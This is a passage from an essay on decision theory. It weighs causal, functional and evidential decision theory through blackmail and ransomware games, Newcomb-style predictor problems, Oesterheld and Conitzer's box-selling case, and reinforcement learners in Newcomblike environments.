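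Biases can't help in every game. If one player has an act that is strictly best whatever the other does, the outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. So in the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect.

The attacked company has a similar problem. Once it has lost access to its files, paying is cheaper than refusing, whatever it believes about how the attacker chooses her victims. A bias about the attacker could make the company refuse only if it affected what the company expects her to do next, for example if it thought she would unlock the files for free. Otherwise, the company would have to misjudge the damage in order to refuse.

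### A useful belief without a reason for it

The company's false belief saves it $100, but this is no evidence that its files are worth $50, so the company may still have no good reason to hold the belief.

Heller and Winter's results don't require the players to have such a reason. On one interpretation of their model, newcomers to a population copy the beliefs of successful members, so useful biases can spread even if nobody sees why they are useful. On another, an unbiased player chooses a biased agent to play on its behalf. For example, the company's directors could know that the files are worth $10,000 but leave any decision about ransoms to a manager who thinks they are worth $50. If attackers investigate the company after the appointment, even directors who follow CDT have good reason to appoint her, because doing so causes the attackers to stay away.

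For the same reason, the manager can't give herself the belief. To see why the belief is useful, she has to know that the files are worth more than $50, and then she no longer has it.

A free and accurate audit of the files would therefore harm a CDT company that underestimates their value, provided attackers could tell that the company had read it. The company would learn that the damage would be $10,000 and become willing to pay, so the attacker would take $100 from it. By contrast, a free test could never have lowered the expected value of the doctor's best choice among the three drugs, because the drugs didn't depend on what she was going to learn. A company that follows FDT can also read the audit safely, since it would refuse to pay a sufficiently accurate predictor anyway.

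If the CDT company already has the audit, refusing to believe it is a careless error. The evidence shows that the damage would be $10,000, whatever the company would gain by believing otherwise. The company might have a practical reason to avoid reading the report, but that doesn't make the report any less likely to be true.

### Changing what the agent wants

Schwarz proposes another way to protect an agent from blackmail: change its desires rather than its decision theory or beliefs. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin both himself and Stormy than submit, he should expose her according to CDT. She foresees this and doesn't blackmail him. To design a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others.

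He uses the same approach for a prisoner's dilemma between twins. Each gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other gets ten years. A twin that cares equally about both sentences has no reason to confess, because confessing raises their combined sentence from two years to ten if the other stays silent and leaves it at ten if the other confesses.

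In the ransomware game, the company's pride would have to make paying feel at least $9,900 worse than it is. Its threat to refuse would then pass the game theorists' test, because refusing is what it would want to do after an attack. Unlike a false belief, pride can also survive an audit. But it makes the company less flexible than FDT does, as these financial results show:

| Company | Perfect predictor | Attacker known to attack everyone |
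|---|---|---|
| Accurate CDT | −$100 | −$100 |
| Accurate FDT | $0 | −$100 |
| CDT, thinks the damage would be $50 | $0 | −$10,000 |
| CDT, with enough pride | $0 | −$10,000 |

The proud company would rather lose its files than give in, so it doesn't consider the last result a mistake, but a designer who added the pride only to save money would consider it a mistake.

The commenter who defended FDT in October 2022 objected that changing an agent's desires abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. On this view, a thought experiment works like a software test. The goals are fixed, the decision theory produces a strategy, and the strategy gets a score. If we can change the goals whenever a theory scores badly, we no longer have a standard for comparing theories. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing the test, and that by his own standard FDT fails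 all the cases he had described.

The objection is fair if we are asking which theory makes the best choices for an agent that wants only money. The proud company wants something else, so its success doesn't show that CDT serves such an agent well. But Schwarz was also discussing how to design an agent, and a designer may be free to choose what the agent wants.

A designer could make the pride more selective, so that the company would refuse to pay extortionists who chose it because they expected it to pay, but would pay those who attack everyone. It would then do as well against both attackers as an FDT company with accurate beliefs. But it would have to know which attacker it was facing. If it mistook an indiscriminate attacker for a predictor, it would refuse to pay and lose $10,000, just as the mistaken FDT company did.

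## Does misreading the problem count for causal or for functional decision theory?

In the ransomware game, a company that followed FDT and understood its attacker lost nothing, but one that followed FDT and mistook an indiscriminate attacker for a predictor lost $10,000. A company that followed CDT and knew the payoffs would have lost $100 to either attacker, so which theory does better depends on whether we count the mistakes.

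Yudkowsky and Soares don't count cases where the agent misreads the problem. They claim that FDT seems "superior" to both its rivals in every fair dilemma, meaning one where the agent has accurate beliefs and only its behavior in that dilemma affects the outcome. Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, and in *On Functional Decision Theory* he quotes a slightly different claim from the manuscript. In that version, FDT does at least as well as its rivals, and the outcome may depend on the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior".

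Both differences matter. "At least as well" is safer than "superior" because the three theories agree about most ordinary problems, such as whether the student should study for her exam. Without the word "counterfactual", the claim wouldn't clearly cover FDT's most distinctive successes. What predictor A puts in the transparent box depends on what the agent would do if it saw a full one, and a two-boxer never sees a full one. If fairness depended only on actual behavior, that problem would be unfair, and FDT's good results in it would be irrelevant to the claim.

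### What the first condition leaves out

Schwarz puts two question marks after the word "accurate" when he quotes it. Presumably the word means that the agent is right about its options, the payoffs, how the predictor works and how often she errs, though such an agent can still be unlucky. It can't mean that the agent knows everything, because an agent that knew what was in the closed box would no longer face Newcomb's problem.

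The condition therefore excludes the agent that lost $999,000 by mistaking a simulator for a gene reader, and the one that confused two transparent-box predictors and got nothing. This would hardly matter if mistakes hurt followers of every theory equally, but they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with a computer program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an agent that follows FDT refuses. If the figure is 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and the agent pays. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.011%, at which refusing would cost only $110.)

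Suppose the agent believes the error rate is 0.09% when it is really 5%. It refuses to pay and loses $50,000 on average. A follower of CDT pays the $1,000 whatever it believes about the error rate.

It is still reasonable to set false beliefs aside when comparing rules for choosing. CDT also gives bad results when the agent's beliefs are bad enough. An agent that follows FDT can allow for doubts it knows it has, as the company did when it paid because there was a 2% chance that the attacker attacked everyone. The danger is overconfidence about the predictor, and we can't tell from Yudkowsky and Soares's claim which theory an overconfident agent would be better off following.

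### Is the second condition neutral?

A condition like the second is necessary, because anyone can invent a problem that punishes the followers of a particular theory. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks the act that comes first in the alphabet. Its followers would do well if a predictor rewarded them for following it. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different, because she responds only to whether the agent takes one box, not to why.

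Schwarz objects that how the theories compare depends on what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behavior. If the dependence is evidential, EDT will often do better than FDT, and its followers will say this is the right standard. A follower of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT agents do better over the long run in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

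Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar complaint. Followers of CDT can say that their theory gets the most utility causally, and followers of EDT that theirs gets the most evidentially, so each theory wins by its own standard. He adds that followers of EDT end up healthier in the smoking lesion problem because they smoke less. But giving up smoking doesn't remove a lesion, so EDT's followers would be healthier as a group only if they were already less likely to have the lesion.

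Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and other agents may win, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Intuitively, we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting as a copy of itself does. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to convert every unfair problem into a matching one for another theory.

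A commenter on Schwarz's essay suggested a more everyday example, which Schwarz then spelled out. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She explains that just before paying him, she had read about FDT and worked out that it would recommend returning the $9. This amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the $9, because he associates returning it with ending up with $11 and refusing with $10. If he follows CDT, he keeps the whole $20.

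The commenter considers this fair by any normal definition, because Alice's behavior doesn't depend on which theory Fred follows. But her behavior depends on what FDT recommends rather than on what Fred would do, and the two match only if he follows FDT. A defender of FDT can reasonably call the problem unfair for the same reason as the game with the copy, but needs the missing definition to show that this reasoning doesn't also exclude Newcomb's problem.

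### Comparing agents in the same situation

In a January 2019 comment, Schwarz proposes instead to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about". Someone who is already being blackmailed for $1 does better by paying, and someone looking at a full transparent box does better by taking both boxes. Schwarz concludes that, by this test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He accepts that FDT agents often do better on average across a population, and that he can't prove his test is the right one.

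To apply Schwarz's test, we need to know when two agents are in the same situation. If the contents of the closed box are part of the situation, two-boxers do $1,000 better in every version of Newcomb's problem. If the situation includes only what the agent can see, followers of FDT average $990,000 and followers of CDT average $11,000. The test therefore can't settle the standard problem. But when the boxes are transparent, the agent can see everything in them, so both ways of describing the situation favor taking the extra $1,000.

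Schwarz also offers a case, Procreation, in which he thinks followers of FDT have much worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having the child. Suppose a good life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 90 and never existing 0. FDT then makes this recommendation if he would have more than a 10% chance of not existing had it recommended otherwise. A follower of CDT in his position would not have a child and would have a good life.

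One commenter replied that the father had no such reason to have a child, since his existence, unlike the son's, didn't depend on his own choice. He must therefore have faced a different problem, so the two decisions wouldn't be linked. The father would have the same reason only if the grandfather had also followed FDT, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that the man only needs reason to *believe* that his father faced the same choice. Schwarz also wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case before giving up the example. But if the belief is false, Procreation doesn't meet the accurate-beliefs condition, and is another example of an FDT agent that suffers because it misunderstands its problem.

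Another commenter objected that the payoffs change with the theory, because the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while the FDT agent chooses between a bad life and none. Whether this is right depends on which theory the fathers followed. If every father followed the same theory as his son, CDT fathers would have avoided having children, and few CDT sons would exist to have the good life. If every father followed FDT, CDT sons would do better, but the father's decision, like Alice's, would then have depended on what FDT recommends and not on what his son would do.

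Even if Procreation isn't a fair problem, it shows how much FDT can require an agent to suppose. The man has to suppose that everyone who followed FDT in the same position chose differently, including people who died before he was born, and not only that he himself had been a different sort of person.

### More to get wrong

Another of Schwarz's readers pointed out that a follower of CDT can treat a predictor as a black box, whereas a follower of FDT needs to know how the predictor makes her predictions and why she sometimes errs. That gives followers of FDT more ways to misread the problem.

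However, CDT is less sensitive to mistakes about the predictor partly because it makes less use of correct information about the predictor. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes even when it knows the predictor is simulating it, so misunderstanding the predictor doesn't lower its payoff any further.

An agent that follows CDT can also go wrong in a way specific to that theory, by mistaking when the predictor acts. Suppose she waits to see the agent's choice before deciding whether to fill the closed box, but the agent thinks she has already decided. The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Even by CDT's standard it has lost $999,000, because taking only the closed box would have caused her to put the million in. The opposite mistake can be profitable. If the agent wrongly thinks she will decide after it chooses, it takes only the closed box, and a predictor who foresaw this will already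 have put the million there.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

So far, CDT's defenders have been able to say that its followers do badly only because someone gave them worse options. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for a problem where that defense doesn't work, because the agent could have walked away without losing anything.

A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each. The agent can buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what the agent would do and put $3 in each box that she expected it not to buy. The agent knows that her predictions are 75% accurate. It can't randomize in a way she couldn't foresee.

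Whichever box the agent buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3. The average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so an EDT agent buys nothing.

A follower of CDT uses the probabilities it had before considering its own choice. Let p₁ and p₂ be its credences that the seller expected it to buy the first box or the second. The boxes then have chances 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ of containing money. Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is no higher than one half, so at least one box has an even chance or better of containing $3. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 by buying that box, so it buys, but it loses 25 cents on average.

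The seller doesn't need to predict very well. If she is right only 51% of the time, she can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. A follower of CDT still expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer think most people are predictable enough for this, and mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that, over about 2.2 million rounds, had reportedly won 61% more than it had lost.

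A misperception can't explain the loss, because the agent knows how accurate the seller is and, once it has paid, agrees with her that the box is worth only 75 cents. In a second version of the offer, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent treats its choice on Tuesday like any other event it can forecast. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20 cents. It has now lost money for certain, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Ahmed gives a related example in *Frustration and Delay*. The agent can choose between two boxes now, or take a free $1,000 and choose in five minutes. An agent that follows CDT turns down the $1,000, which leaves it $1,000 poorer and no better off in any other way.

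FDT avoids the seller's trap only if her prediction tracks the agent's reasoning. If she instead gets her 75% accuracy by testing for a gene that goes with preferring one box to the other, FDT treats the gene as a mere correlation. It then values the boxes the way CDT does, and the agent buys one and loses 25 cents on average. (The agent mustn't be able to notice this preference, or it could buy the other box.) If the agent isn't sure whether the prediction tracks its reasoning, and thinks the boxes are equally likely to contain the money, it expects to lose 25 cents by buying if the prediction does and to gain 50 cents if it doesn't. It will therefore buy unless it is more than two-thirds confident that the prediction tracks its reasoning. Only an agent that follows EDT refuses without needing to know how the seller makes her predictions.

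Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the gene test makes the problem unfair. The problem is unfair by their standard, but the agent could still have kept its dollar.

### Staying undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT recommends buying a box. On the version of CDT he prefers, an agent should choose an act only if it looks best at the moment of choice, when the agent can treat its own leaning as evidence about the prediction. If the agent leans toward the first box, the second looks better, and vice versa. If it leans toward buying nothing, both boxes probably contain $3 and it should buy one. No choice is stable, so the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the agent will pick the box with the money about half the time and make an average of 50 cents, while followers of EDT make nothing.

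But then the seller isn't 75% accurate, so this is a different problem. If she *can* foresee how the indecision will end, Schwarz thinks there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He finds it intuitively better not to buy, and suggests that the norms of rationality might not determine what to do. CDT then doesn't recommend the loss, but it gives the agent no advice when walking away seems obviously right. Tossing a coin may not help either. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who watches for a coin toss and empties both boxes if she sees one. Followers of CDT won't toss a coin in front of her, because that would cause the boxes to be empty.

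Schwarz is more puzzled by a case from Gallow. Three boxes are arranged in a circle. The agent takes one and can then pay $60 to exchange it for the next. A predictor has left the box she expects the agent to end up with empty, put $100 in the box after it, and put a debt of $100 in the box before it. If the agent expects to exchange its box, it should think that it is holding the debt and that the next box is empty, so exchanging is $40 better than keeping. If it expects to keep its box, it should think that its box is empty and the next one holds $100, so exchanging is again $40 better. A follower of CDT therefore always pays and ends up $60 poorer, while a follower of EDT keeps its box and breaks even.

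Schwarz replies that the predictor gave the CDT agent a box containing a debt and the EDT agent an empty one, so the set-up favors EDT, though more subtly than Newcomb's problem does. That may be right, but the reply brings back the question of fairness that the search for avoidable losses was meant to sidestep.

### What repeated play can teach

An agent that plays Newcomb's problem a thousand times will learn that the closed box is nearly always full for agents that take only that box. A follower of CDT can accept this and still take both, because the record doesn't show that taking one box *causes* the other to be full. Experience changes its choice only if its choices affect later predictions. If the predictor simply expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking only the closed box in one round means it will be full in the next, and CDT recommends doing so in every round but the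 last. If the predictor instead simulates each choice accurately, regardless of what the agent did before, the agent takes both boxes every time and gets $1,000 a round.

An agent could also learn without any theory of causes, by keeping track of how much each act has earned. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies computer programs that do this. The programs estimate the reward for each act, usually choose the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes try the others. If the predictor forecasts individual acts with 99% accuracy, one-boxing will average $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so such a program will learn to take one box.

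Bell and colleagues focus on a predictor who knows the program's policy, meaning how likely it is to choose each act, but can't foresee its random choices. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 or nothing and the open box contains 5. If the program takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the closed box with probability p. One-boxing then earns an average of 10p and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. At p = 0.9, for example, the averages are 9 and 14, and at p = 0.1 they are 1 and 6. The program learns that two-boxing earns more and does it more often, which lowers p. Eventually it always takes both boxes and earns 5 a round, when it could have earned 10 by always taking one.

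They prove that if a program of this kind keeps exploring and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose acts are all best given that the agent has that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. The program's final estimates are correct, since an agent known to take both boxes gets 5 by doing so and nothing by taking one. But they are estimates of what each act earns under the current policy, so they can't reveal that a different policy would have earned more. (A program that stops exploring early might stay with one-boxing if it happened to settle there.)

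The same thing could happen to self-driving cars. Suppose an experiment randomly assigns a car to drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others. Other drivers can't tell which, so the results favor careful driving. Once many self-driving cars are on the road and everyone knows they drive carefully, people start cutting in front of them. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, but other drivers respond to the cars' policy.

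Some programs never settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts the agent's policy and waits for the agent in Damascus or Aleppo. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which a program can't do if it nearly always picks the option it currently rates highest.

A program can avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners usually arrive at the policy with the highest evidential expected value, but aren't sure how practical the approach is for larger problems.

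An agent that tries different policies over many rounds can even tell a simulator from a gene reader, because only the simulator's predictions change with the policy. A follower of FDT could therefore learn from experience to correct the mistake that loses it the most, provided that the predictor keeps using the same method and the agent can bear the losses from experimenting. It can't do this in the Bomb case, which happens only once.

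### What to do now and what to be committed to

Perhaps CDT and FDT aren't rivals. Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes useful dispositions from rational acts. He grants that being disposed to refuse blackmail can make someone better off, but thinks a person already being blackmailed should pay $100 to avoid ruin. On this view, FDT might describe useful dispositions, but decision theory is about acts, so FDT's better average results are no evidence against CDT.

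Commitment theory, the friendlier proposal from the Bomb case, starts from a claim both sides accept, that you should bind yourself to refuse blackmail if you can do so before a predictor decides whether to blackmail you. Since you can't foresee every such case, you could make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. FDT's supporters would then be working out what that commitment covers. A hitchhiker who has made it can stand at the cash machine, agree that paying gains him nothing, and pay anyway. He doesn't have to believe that he is affecting the driver's past decision.

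CDT itself can give different answers about plans and acts. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses an example of Ahmed's in which the open box is empty and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about its choice. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

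| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

The best plan in each column includes a bet that she was wrong. But when the agent has to bet, it is almost certain that she was right and bets accordingly. Schwarz doesn't think this is a flaw in CDT, because an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like someone else's.

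The example also shows that making a plan isn't enough to get FDT's results. An agent that takes one box and then bets on the predictor will nearly always collect $125. If it had committed to either of the plans that CDT ranks best in some column, an accurate predictor would have left it with $75 or a loss of $25. Commitment theory therefore needs to assess commitments as though the prediction varied with them, which a follower of CDT would do only for predictions that haven't been made yet. The proposal's author replies that earlier predictions don't matter, because nobody has modeled people closely enough before they made the commitment. That may be true of people, but it is a belief about predictors that could be false.

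Separating the two questions also doesn't settle what the agent should do when the blackmail letter arrives. If its commitment leaves it no choice, it needs no advice. If it can still choose, Bentham's Bulldog would tell it to pay and FDT recommends refusing, so they still disagree. A good predictor will also have foreseen whether the agent would keep its commitment, so a commitment it was going to break never protected it. To benefit from committing, the agent must treat its commitment as a reason to refuse, and under CDT it has no such reason unless it cares about keeping its word.

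An agent that does care still has to decide what it committed itself to. Suppose the FDT company that mistook an indiscriminate attacker for a predictor had made the general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Given the facts, it would have been good to commit to paying this attacker, but given the company's beliefs, it would have been good to commit to refusing. The general commitment could mean either, and the company can follow only the second interpretation, because it doesn't know that it has misread its attacker.
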